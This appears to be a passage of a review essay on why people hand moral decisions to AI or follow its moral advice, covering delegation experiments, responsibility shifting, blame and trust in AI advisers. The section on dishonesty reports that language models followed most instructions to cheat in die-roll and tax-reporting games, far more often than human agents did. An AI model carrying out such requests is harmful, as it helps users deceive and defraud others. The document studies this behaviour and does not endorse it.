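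This affects hospitals and courts as much as patients. If a hospital can't tell good decisions from bad ones, it can't keep the good programs and drop the bad ones, and the 80% and 30% in the example move closer together. Years of use are then no evidence that a program is good, because a bad one would have survived just as long.

Familiarity with transplant software is reasonable evidence that it is reliable if somebody tracks outcomes and can drop a program that does badly. The number of transplants doesn't measure fairness, though, so familiarity is weak evidence that the software's priorities are fair unless the people who adopted it also examined those priorities.

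### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No study has varied how often people encounter an AI system separately from how well it performs, and then let them hand it a real moral decision. Jones and colleagues come closest, but all their participants had the same number of conversations.

Suppose a charity gives small emergency grants, and participants choose whether an AI system or a human panel will pick the next recipients. The charity carries out their choice and nobody can override it. Before choosing, participants read short notices about past rounds of grants. Some participants see the AI in one notice and others see it in ten, with notices on other subjects added so that everyone reads the same amount. All participants see the human panel equally often.

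The notices also differ in the results they report. In the good-record version, later home visits confirmed that nearly all the AI's grants went to people in serious need, a higher share than the panel's. In the bad-record version, the AI did clearly worse than the panel. A third version gives no results. To make both records genuine, the researchers could build a strong and a weak system, then pay the applicants whom the weak one wrongly passed over.

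Participants would also need to know why the AI appears so often, or they might infer quality from the frequency. The researchers would tell most of them, truthfully, that a computer picked at random which rounds the AI handled. Two extra groups would see no results but learn that each charity in the notices had tested the AI and chosen it. The explanations then predict different effects of going from one notice to ten:

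| Explanation | No results, random use | No results, chosen after tests | Good record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking or ease of processing | More delegation | More delegation | More delegation | Little change |
| Inferring quality from deployment | No change | More delegation | No change | No change |
| Learning from results | No change | No change | More delegation | Less delegation |

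The groups with no results and random use matter most, because extra exposure gives them no evidence of merit. If they still delegated more after ten notices, familiarity would have an effect of its own. Several explanations could be true at once, and their effects would then add up. Another group could read ten notices about one charity's tests, to see how many people treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

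Reading about a system isn't the same as using it, so a longer version could have people work with the AI over several weeks. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose starting some people on the algorithm later than others. Researchers can then compare new users with people who have used it from the start, at the same point in time, and the difference shows the effect of habit.

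The results of such a trial could be used in formal models of behaviour. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes one judge who always follows an algorithm after seeing its recommendations often enough, and another who follows it less as its error rate rises. The first judge responds to exposure and the second to reliability, though real judges may respond to both.

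The experiment would need more than 3,000 people across its eight main groups, because each would need about 390 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in delegation from 50% to 60%.

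## What other motives lead people to hand a moral decision to an AI?

A doctor on a kidney panel might let software choose the patients to avoid being the person who left someone on the waiting list, even if the doctor doesn't believe the software chooses well and hasn't heard of any other hospital using it. This is responsibility shifting, which means delegating in order to feel less responsible for an outcome or to be held less responsible by others. Economists had found that people do this with human delegates before anyone looked for it with AI. Some philosophers consider one version of it wrong in itself. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) uses the term "agency laundering" for obscuring one's responsibility by inserting a technological system into the decision.

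### A choice between two donations

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, looked for responsibility shifting in two experiments with 5,639 participants, most of whom faced a real decision. If a participant did nothing, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough to buy one child a mosquito net. The participant could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A. Both charities prevent deaths among young children, and the charity evaluator GiveWell rates both highly. The researchers paid the donation for one in ten participants, and the choice didn't affect participants' own pay.

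Before choosing, participants could press a button to delegate. The button gave the decision to an AI for some participants and to another participant picked at random for the others. People who delegated never learned which charity got the money. Each participant could either decide for themselves or use the one delegate on offer, so nobody chose between the AI and the person.

In the first experiment, with 800 participants who were mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated the decision when they could give it to an AI and 6.75% when they could give it to a person. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% for an AI and 18.3% for a person. The gap didn't differ significantly between the two countries, or by age, gender or ethnicity. Some participants in the first experiment chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy instead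 of which charity to support, and this made no significant difference either.

Perhaps people avoided the human delegate because they didn't want to burden a stranger. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment with 592 Americans and told some of them that the stranger had already decided and wouldn't have to do anything more. Of that group, 11.6% delegated, compared with 11% under the original wording and 18.6% when the delegate was an AI.

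However, the experiments don't show that people would rather delegate to an AI than to a qualified human. The human delegate was a random participant, not an expert on charities, and nobody had a reason to expect better judgment from one. A doctor who can pass a decision to a committee of experienced colleagues has a much better human alternative.

Participants also learned almost nothing about the AI. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated the same kind of people who served as human delegates. Participants didn't know this or how well the system performed, so its record can't have been what attracted them to it.

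### What delegators said about their reasons

The first experiment asked people to explain their choice in their own words. These are the reasons of the 95 who delegated, worked out from the published percentages:

| Reason for delegating | To a person (27 people) | To an AI (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate would decide better | 1 (4%) | 30 (44%) |
| The decision was difficult, or no clear preference | 14 (52%) | 22 (32%) |
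| Too little information | 5 (19%) | 7 (10%) |
| Wanted to hand over responsibility | 12 (44%) | 13 (19%) |

Taken at face value, these answers favour perceived merit. About 400 people could delegate to an AI and about 400 to a person, and 41 more chose to delegate to the AI. Almost the same number in each group said they wanted to hand over responsibility. By far the largest difference was in how many expected a better decision.

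It is less clear what a "better decision" would have been. Among students who made the choice themselves, 56% gave to Helen Keller International and 44% to the Against Malaria Foundation, while in the American sample 65% chose the malaria charity. An AI can't be more accurate than a person on a question like this in the way it can be when reading a scan.

People may also give the reason that reflects best on them. In the second experiment, delegators ticked their reasons on a list. Those who had only imagined the donation were more likely to say they wanted to hand over responsibility than those who had delegated a real one. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people admit this motive more easily when nothing depends on the decision.

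### Signs of responsibility shifting

If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should do it more when the responsibility is real. This is why the second experiment had both real and imagined donations:

| | Real donation | Imagined donation |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated to an AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Delegated to a person | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Rating of AI's moral ability (1 to 5), AI available | 2.81 | 2.63 |
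| Rating of AI's moral ability (1 to 5), person available | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Delegation to the AI rose when the donation was real, as Hüholt and Szech had predicted. But delegation to a person fell, which they had not predicted, and the fall was larger than the rise. A general wish to escape responsibility can't explain both changes. The researchers suggest that people feel that if a human is going to decide, it should be them, and that delegating to an AI doesn't provoke this feeling. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the result.

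The ratings of responsibility are weaker evidence than they first appear. Participants rated how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be and whether they had a moral duty to decide. On the combined five-point scale, delegators scored about three-quarters of a point lower than people who kept the decision if the delegate was a person, and a full point lower if it was an AI. The averages behind those gaps, calculated from the paper's regression, are:

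| | Kept the decision | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Person available | 3.97 | 3.21 |
| AI available | 4.13 | 3.13 |

People who delegated to an AI and people who delegated to a person reported nearly the same level of responsibility. The drop in responsibility was larger with an AI mostly because people who kept the decision reported more responsibility when they had turned down an AI than when they had turned down a person. This could happen if the AI attracted more of the people who cared little about deciding, so that those who kept the decision were a more conscientious group. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't tell whether delegating reduced people's sense of responsibility or whether people who wanted less responsibility chose to delegate.

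### When the wish to delegate changes the belief

The ratings of AI's moral ability matter most for the question of merit. Participants rated three statements, including "AI can make good moral decisions". When they could delegate to an AI, they gave higher ratings if the donation was real than if it was imagined (2.81 against 2.63). When they could delegate to a person, whether the donation was real made no difference to the ratings. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the difference can't be just the result of people who already admired AI being more likely to delegate to it.

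Hüholt and Szech interpret this as motivated belief, in which people who want to be rid of a decision persuade themselves that the AI is good at making it. A delegator who says "the AI will decide better" could then be sincere, even though the wish to delegate produced the belief. Usually, people form an impression of a system first and then decide whether to rely on it.

Such beliefs are easier to hold when people lack information. Economists use the term "moral wiggle room" for uncertainty that lets people act in their own interest without thinking badly of themselves. It is hard to persuade yourself that a random stranger has better moral judgment than you do, but much easier to believe this of a machine when you know nothing about how it works.

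Another explanation doesn't involve self-deception. Participants may have inferred that the AI was good because university researchers were letting it direct real donations. They would have less reason to infer this about an imaginary AI, and none in an experiment that offered only a human delegate. This explanation therefore predicts the same order of ratings: 2.81, 2.63 and 2.47.

The two explanations could be separated by adding a group who learn that an AI is directing other participants' real donations but who must make their own choice. If this group rated AI's ability as highly as people who could delegate did, inference would be the better explanation. If they rated it lower, the wish to delegate probably matters.

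Real and imagined donations differ by only 0.18 points on average, but the difference could be larger among people who delegated. People who had delegated to the AI rated its ability at 3.50, while those who had turned it down rated it at 2.42, almost the same as the 2.41 from people who had turned down a human delegate. Participants gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

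A flattering belief about AI also lasts longer if nobody examines it. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026) reports two experiments, with 393 and 492 people, in which participants saw an AI's decision and could then look at an explanation of it. Most looked, but those who were more concerned with protecting their existing views were less likely to, especially when the AI had disagreed with them. The participants had not delegated anything, so it is unknown whether people who delegate avoid explanations in the same way.

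### Delegating for gain

In the donation experiments, people had nothing to gain from delegating except relief from the choice. An early review, *Bad Machines Corrupt Good Morals*, warned that AI delegates may also let people profit from unethical behaviour while still feeling good about themselves.

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman studied these motives with a dictator game, in which one player divides money with another who has no say. The first player had $10 and could involve ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% involved it even though this made the experiment much longer, so saving time was not their motive.

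Players who involved ChatGPT gave the recipient significantly less. People with more generous attitudes were more likely to involve it, so the players who did so probably weren't meaner to begin with. Players who thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to use it. To check whether any go-between would have the same effect, the researchers compared ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps.

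This is better evidence of responsibility shifting than the donation experiments, because familiarity and merit give people little reason to use a chatbot to deliver a payment code. It is weaker evidence about full delegation, because the players handed over only the transfer.

Delegation can also make people less honest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, report 13 experiments, the first of which used a simple test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had to instruct a machine to do it:

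| How the reports were made | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported each roll | 95% |
| The participant told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| The participant chose honest or dishonest examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People were more likely to ask for cheating when they could specify it less exactly. Everyone in the first experiment's machine groups had to delegate, so dishonest people choosing to delegate can't explain the low rates of honesty there. The rates were nearly the same in the second experiment among participants who chose to delegate.

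The second experiment gives less support to the idea that people delegate *in order to* cheat. About half of participants delegated whichever method they had, although the researchers had expected more to do so with the dial or the training examples, which let people cheat without saying so. These vaguer methods did change what people asked the machine to do. In later experiments where participants tried both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future.

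People also weren't much more willing to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person. When they wrote instructions in ordinary language, their willingness did not differ significantly in the die-roll task. In a tax-reporting game, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their earnings and a person to declare 85.0%.

The delegates' responses differed far more. Human agents followed only about 25 to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 followed about 60% of these instructions in the tax game and 95% in the die-roll task. In an additional study, participants chose agents based on their past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Here people delegated because of how the system performed, but they valued its dishonest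 reports. A system that performs well for its user in this way can have little merit for anyone else.

Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested why the dial had such a large effect. Some of their 788 participants could preview what the machine would report at each setting. They tried about seven settings on average, but cheated no less than those without the preview. Relabelling the ends of the dial "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" raised the share who chose complete honesty from 11% to 30%. People were therefore more comfortable with cheating when it had a respectable name, and ignorance of what the machine would do was not their main excuse. A hospital manager might likewise set matching software to "maximize efficiency" without admitting that this puts the patients who are hardest to match at the back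 of the queue.

Responsibility can also become diluted when many people contribute to a decision. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021) varied how much each participant's choices affected an algorithm that learned from those choices. More participants chose selfishly when each had less influence, although their financial incentives hadn't changed.

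### Whether delegators escape blame

Delegating a decision protects a person from blame only if other people accept the excuse, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In Gogoll and Uhl's *Rage against the machine* (2018), people hesitated to let a machine do tasks whose results affected a third party, and observers were fairly critical of those who did. Neither the machine's perceived usefulness nor people's trust in it explained this, so Gogoll and Uhl suspected that people dislike the use of machines in the moral domain in itself.

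A later experiment found that observers can be more lenient once a machine has failed. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 participants at a German university solve visual puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's pay. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the participants did. The people affected could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, depending on what had happened. On average, they gave these rewards after a failure:

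| Kind of delegate available | Failed through own work | Failed through delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 |

Only the difference in the bottom row was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.041). The paper doesn't report a direct test of whether an algorithm is a better excuse than a person, so the algorithm's advantage could be due to chance. The results may also differ from Gogoll and Uhl's because the tasks were different. The earlier experiment used a mathematical task, where people seldom expect a machine to fail, while the later one used image recognition to make mistakes seem more likely.

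The puzzle experiment also provides some evidence that merit matters. Participants saw how well the potential delegate had performed, and those who thought they had made more mistakes themselves were more likely to delegate. They judged their own performance fairly accurately, so their willingness to delegate roughly matched how poorly they had actually done.

Feier and colleagues conclude that participants weren't delegating to avoid punishment. Part of their reason is that delegation rates didn't differ significantly between the algorithm (56.2%) and the person (46.1%). But this ten-point gap is as large as the one in the donation experiments, and 149 people are too few to detect it reliably, so the data can't rule out an additional attraction to machines.

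A selfish person who follows an AI's advice may get no special leniency. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could give up some of their own pay to punish selfish behaviour. They punished those who had followed selfish advice from an AI just as much as those who had followed it from a human.

People don't always feel less responsible when a machine is involved. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had participants in a dictator game make a joint decision with either a person or a machine. The kind of partner made no detectable difference to how responsible or guilty participants felt.

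Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the opposite of responsibility shifting. Participants imagined a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and nobody knew which member had caused it. People who pictured themselves on the team took more responsibility when their partner was an AI than when it was human (47.8 against 40.8 on a 100-point scale in the first study, and 55.6 against 45.3 in the fourth). Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, so they held the human more responsible.

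These findings may be compatible with the donation experiments, because a team member stays involved in the decision while a delegator hands it over. A doctor who checks and signs the software's list may feel more responsible than one who shares the work with a colleague. A doctor who lets the list go out unread and never hears what happened to the patients may feel less responsible than either. No experiment has compared these arrangements using the same decision.

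### Observers, deciders and the people affected

Most surveys in which people object to machines making moral decisions ask them to judge as observers. An observer can insist on a human doctor, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants did, without facing any personal consequences. People who have to make the decision themselves also have to live with having made it, and they can avoid that by delegating. The people affected by the decision have other concerns, such as whether it is fair and whether they benefit from it.

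Freisinger and Schneider's *Only a Coward hides behind AI?* (2021) found that people were less willing to let an AI decide on layoffs when acting for someone else than when acting on their own behalf. Those affected by the decision didn't generally prefer a human. FHV's *Are we delegating responsibility to AI?* (2026), a university's summary of Freisinger and Schneider's later journal article, describes the same pattern. According to Hüholt and Szech, the main reason people gave for delegating in the later study's interviews was relief from responsibility.

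Responsibility seems to make some people want to hand the decision over, but people acting for others delegate less, which FHV attributes to their sense of duty towards third parties. These opposing effects could also explain why making the donation real increased delegation to an AI and reduced delegation to a person.

Differences between roles don't fully explain why the donation experiments found much more interest in AI than the earlier surveys did. Bigman and Gray offered people a doctor as the alternative, while Hüholt and Szech offered them their own judgment or a stranger's. The donation would also help children whichever way it went, whereas a wrong decision about surgery could kill a child. And the donation experiments took place after ChatGPT had become widely known. As Hüholt and Szech acknowledge, people may now trust an AI's moral judgment more than the average person's. If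 so, familiarity and perceived merit would help explain the difference.

Most deciders also behaved as the surveys would predict, with about 70% choosing for themselves even when the donation was real and an AI was available. People who found the choice hard were more likely to delegate it, to an AI or a person. In the second experiment, 17% of those who found it very easy delegated, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult. If doctors behave the same way, staff at a hospital whose patients mostly want humans to decide could hand the most difficult cases to the software.

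## Do people follow AI moral advice that they say they distrust?

Some people who bring a moral problem to an AI want only advice. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to skip a friend's birthday party for a concert can still ignore the answer. People say they trust the same moral advice less when it comes from an AI than from a human. But in studies, advice from an AI changes people's answers about as much as advice from a human, or nearly as much.

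### Less trust for the same advice

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first two, participants read a dilemma, said what should be done, and then saw an adviser's recommendation. In one dilemma, people are hiding in a cellar from enemy soldiers, who will find them unless someone smothers a crying baby. Some advisers gave utilitarian advice, which favours whatever has the best results overall, and recommended smothering the baby. Others gave deontological advice, which gives priority to duties such as not killing, and recommended against it. Some participants read that their advisers were human experts, and the rest read that they were AI systems.

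The advice was identical, but people trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following it. In the second study, the standardised effect on trust was small to medium (0.29). What the adviser recommended affected trust more. People in that study trusted deontological advisers more than utilitarian ones (0.42), and the best predictor of trust was agreement with the advice.

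People who agreed with a human adviser on one problem expected to agree with that adviser on other problems too, but people who agreed with an AI were less sure they would agree with it again.

These results are all ratings. Participants gave their own answers before they saw the advice and never answered again, so the studies can't show whether anyone followed it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a much larger project, examined both trust and behaviour among 6,896 people in 12 countries. These participants also generally trusted human advisers more than AI, but they tended to move their own judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

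### How far the advice moves people

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. The advice each person read always supported the selfish option or always supported the generous one. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all of it, but some participants read that the author was a philosopher called Frederick Shields. After reading the advice, all participants marked what should be done on a 100-point slider.

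People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read generous advice, and whether the source was a philosopher or an AI made no significant difference. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100).

A study of 189 people is too small to establish that the two sources were equally persuasive. The difference was only about 2 points, but its margin of error, calculated from the published statistics, is about 11 points either way.

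Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, had 1,269 participants and a more extreme dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Participants read advice for or against pushing, which ChatGPT had written in December 2022. They read that it came either from ChatGPT or from "a moral advisor", and it came either with an argument or as a bare recommendation. These are the shares who then thought it right to push the stranger:

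| Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was about as influential as the moral adviser, because the percentages in each column don't differ significantly. But ChatGPT had slightly less influence in both columns. Averaged over advice with and without an argument, the difference was 58 points for the moral adviser and about 48 for ChatGPT. They don't test that gap, but a rough calculation puts it near the usual threshold for significance. People may therefore discount ChatGPT's advice a little, but they still follow most of it.

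The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how much effect each recommendation had by itself. Most people normally think pushing the stranger is wrong, which suggests that the advice to push had a large effect.

By contrast, Wolff's (2026) doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, *What Should (A)I Do?*, found that deontological advice reliably changed people's choices across nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, while utilitarian advice had little effect. The study in 12 countries also found deontological advice from an AI more persuasive than utilitarian advice. Results from a single well-known dilemma may not generalize to others.

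Wolff's other three studies used twenty everyday dilemmas, showed people AI and human advice side by side, and gave people advice after they had decided. None found a meaningful difference in how persuasive the AI and human advice was. When the advisers disagreed, people mostly went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, though those more accepting of AI advice were more likely to follow it. Attitudes to AI may matter more when a human offers a different answer, a situation closer to the choice most surveys ask about.

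### Whether reasons make a difference

In the trolley experiment, people found the advice more plausible when it came with a sound argument, but they were no more likely to follow it. This suggests that the quality of the advice was not why they followed it.

People who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than people who followed the same advice from the moral adviser (4.31 against 3.79 out of 6 when the advice came with an argument). Krügel and colleagues think these people wanted a way out of a painful choice, took the one the advice offered and justified it afterwards. This resembles the motivated belief that Hüholt and Szech suspected in people who delegated a donation. Krügel and colleagues assigned the sources at random, and for that reason they reject the reverse explanation, that people followed the advice because they found it plausible. But the ratings come only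 from people who followed the advice. People with a low opinion of ChatGPT may have followed its advice only when it seemed especially plausible, which would produce the same result without self-deception.

In the third study by Landes and colleagues, 663 people answered a dilemma, read an AI's advice to take the selfish option, and answered again. One group read advice with good reasons. Another read a recommendation without reasons, padded to the same length by restating the dilemma. A third read advice with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

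Advice with good reasons moved people about 10 points towards the selfish option, and advice without reasons moved them about 7, but the difference was not significant. Advice with absurd reasons moved people 7 points away from that option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if nothing looks wrong. The results fit this conclusion, but they are too imprecise to rule out that good reasons make advice modestly more persuasive. Participants also said that good reasons had made them rethink their answers more.

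*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which reasons made a large difference. It adapted Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which actors all give the same wrong answer before the real participant speaks. The 165 participants considered 18 moral dilemmas. One group heard answers from six actors on a video call. Another heard them from what they thought was an AI, though the answers were actually recordings in a robotic voice. A third heard the recordings with a sentence or two of reasoning, and a control group heard nothing. In 12 of the dilemmas, the answers went against common moral norms.

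A lower score on the researchers' index is meant to show more conformity. The group with the actors scored 1.12, the group whose AI gave reasons scored 1.23, and the group whose AI gave bare answers scored 1.56. The gap between the two AI groups is large (0.8 standard deviations), but the index is hard to interpret. It measures distance from "predicted" answers, which the researchers took from the control group, so a low score should mean that people answered as they would have alone, yet the researchers interpret it as conformity. They also report no test of the AI groups against the control group, which would show whether the AI influenced anyone.

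A simpler result, and one that is easier to trust, comes from comparing the answers participants gave aloud with those they gave on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6% when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. People often told the group what it wanted to hear but felt little need to please the AI, so if an AI does change someone's answer, politeness is probably not the reason.

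If reasons did matter in this experiment, the kind of advice could explain why they mattered so little in the others. Selling the laptop for more money is a defensible choice, so advice to do it doesn't seem suspicious even without reasons. But an AI that keeps giving answers most people find wrong seems faulty unless it gives reasons. Several participants who heard only answers without reasons said the AI must be undertrained.

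### A bad record that people notice and ignore

People can also judge advice by the adviser's past performance. Landes and colleagues tested this in their second study, in which 490 people first asked an AI for help with problems of their own choosing. The researchers had set up the AI to be either useful or useless. For example, the useless version advised one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant. Both versions then gave sensible advice on a dilemma the participants had answered earlier, recommending either the selfish or the generous option.

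People noticed the difference in quality. After two exchanges, they rated the useful AI at 38 and the useless one at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. But this is how far their answers moved after the final advice, calculated from the paper's regression, with positive numbers meaning more generous:

| The AI's earlier advice | Final advice was generous | Final advice was selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 |
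| Useless | +11.5 | −17.6 |

A very poor record did not reduce the AI's influence. The AI with that record had a slightly larger effect, but the difference could easily be chance. Participants still rated it less trustworthy at the end and said they were less willing to follow its advice, although they had just followed it as much as everyone else.

This looks very different from the quiz experiment by Jones and colleagues, where students who learned that an adviser had been wrong four times largely stopped listening to it. Those students had no easy way to check the adviser's fifth answer, but someone reading about the laptop can see that the AI's advice is now relevant and coherent. That reader may reasonably decide that its advice about uncles has merit, even though what it said about potted plants was nonsense.

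People's response to the selfish advice raises more doubt about whether they are sensitive to merit. In the first study, people rated the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 for quality and the generous advice at 79. In the second, the same kind of selfish advice shifted people's answers more than the generous advice did. This is partly because most people start on the generous side of the scale, which leaves more room to move towards the selfish end. Even so, people changed their answers by almost 18 points after reading advice of a kind that others had rated as poor.

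People's ratings of advice therefore follow its quality much more closely than their answers do. Their answers mainly respond to gross failures. A doctor who reviewed the kidney software's list in the same way would reject a ranking based on star signs but accept one that gave slightly too much weight to age.

### Choosing between a columnist and a chatbot

The quality of an AI's advice is easier to judge when it appears next to an expert's. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would match his style, then had it respond to the same dilemmas.

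A pilot study asked laypeople, business students and 17 ethics experts, including academics, pastors and a rabbi, to judge moral advice without knowing which advice the AI had written. People who rated single pieces of advice found the two sources about equally useful. People who compared the two directly chose the AI's advice 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few experts to distinguish this from an even split.

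The main experiment had 642 participants, all laypeople, in three groups:

| What participants saw | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues interpret the jump from 27% to 47% as people overcoming their aversion once they see how good the advice is. But the first group said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI, while the other two said which piece of advice was more useful. Someone can find the chatbot's letter more useful and still want to hear from a person. The researchers acknowledge that this difference could explain some of the jump.

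The last two groups answered the same question about the same advice, so they can be compared directly. Naming the sources reduced the AI's share of choices by 7 percentage points. That drop is real but small compared with the preference for humans among people who saw no advice, who chose a human 73% of the time. The experts judged the advice only with its source hidden, so the study can't show whether ethical training makes people more or less wary of advice they know comes from an AI.

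The quality of the advice did seem to matter in four of the dilemmas, where people who had seen the AI's advice chose the AI less often than people who had not. In these dilemmas, Appiah had given clear directions and GPT-4 had been more abstract.

### How to test an adviser when nobody agrees on the answer

People may be sensible to follow an adviser they distrust if the advice is good. Researchers can test an adviser in several ways, even when people disagree about the right answers.

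People can test whether an AI's moral advice is consistent by asking the same question in different words. ChatGPT failed this test in December 2022, when it advised sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five, although only the wording had changed. By the time Krügel and colleagues wrote up their experiment, it recognised the trolley dilemma and declined to take a side. A simple measure of consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. A model that gives one answer to 18 of 20 wordings and the opposite answer to the other two scores 81%, while one that splits ten to ten scores 47%. A high score is only a minimum requirement, because an adviser that always recommended the selfish option would score 100%.

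A good adviser should also change its answer when a morally relevant fact changes, and keep it when an irrelevant one does. Myers and Everett built this test into their last study, with 377 people, to see which kind of adviser people trust. A bomber tells an employee called James to kill one colleague, or everyone else in the building will die. Four advisers, whom the researchers didn't identify as human or AI, each judged three versions of the story:

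| Adviser | Kill one to save 5 | Julie decides instead of James | Kill one to save 1,000 | Participants' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | No | No | No | Highest |
| Always accepts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Middle |
| Responds to the number saved | No | No | Yes | Middle |
| Responds to the employee's gender | No | Yes | No | Lowest |

People recognized the problem with the adviser that responded to gender. But they trusted the adviser that always refused to kill more than the one that responded to the number of lives, even though they agreed with both about equally often. They may value predictability in an adviser, or feel safer with one that never recommends killing. Nearly half (48.5%) picked the adviser that always accepted killing as the most likely to be an AI, so people seem to expect AI to give the advice they like least.

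Choosing which facts are relevant is itself a moral judgment. In an earlier version with 189 people, the researchers increased the number saved by smothering a baby from five to 100 and expected this to matter, but most participants thought it wrong in both cases. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) had a similar problem. It found that language models' moral judgments depended more than people's on whether a dilemma had a personal framing, which is a flaw only if personal involvement shouldn't matter. The 230 people who evaluated the judgments preferred the models' answers overall, but were less likely to agree with those they thought a machine had written.

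Advice could also be judged by whether it agrees with experts, and the comparison with Appiah comes close to doing this. Landes and colleagues also cite Dillion and colleagues (2025), who found that people rated a language model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o, the model used, may have seen some of the expert's columns during training. Both comparisons also measure how much readers like the advice. According to ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026), Appiah attributed the AI's success to its persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". Advice close to what most people already think will please most readers even if it is wrong, and a model trained on the writings of a slave-owning society could have pleased its readers in the same way.

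Judges can instead assess whether each reason is true, relevant and enough to support the recommendation. They would need to do this without knowing the source, and the texts would need to match in style, because style affects how moral an adviser seems. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, people found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. In serious cases, they saw more moral agency in a chatbot that seemed competent. In an experiment in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, people also expected an AI to be more moral when the researchers described it as more intelligent.

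These advice experiments used old models. The trolley advice dates from 2022, GPT-4 from 2023, and the version of GPT-4o used in the laptop experiment from August 2024. Readers already found advice from such models as useful as a respected columnist's. That finding doesn't show how consistent or well reasoned advice from the far more capable models of 2025 and 2026 is, or whether people can tell when it is wrong.

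### Whether regular users follow the advice more

This research shows little about familiarity because the experiments on persuasion seldom account for how much participants already use AI. Meincke and colleagues asked people in their pilot study how familiar they were with AI software, but they don't report how the answers related to people's choices. Landes and colleagues suggest comparing places where people use language models more with places where people use them less, but they haven't yet done so.

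For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues asked 695 Americans how often they seek moral advice from a chatbot, on a scale from never to at least once a day. They wanted to know who asks, and didn't test whether those people follow the advice. The more religious people were, the more often they asked, mainly because they seek moral advice from many sources.

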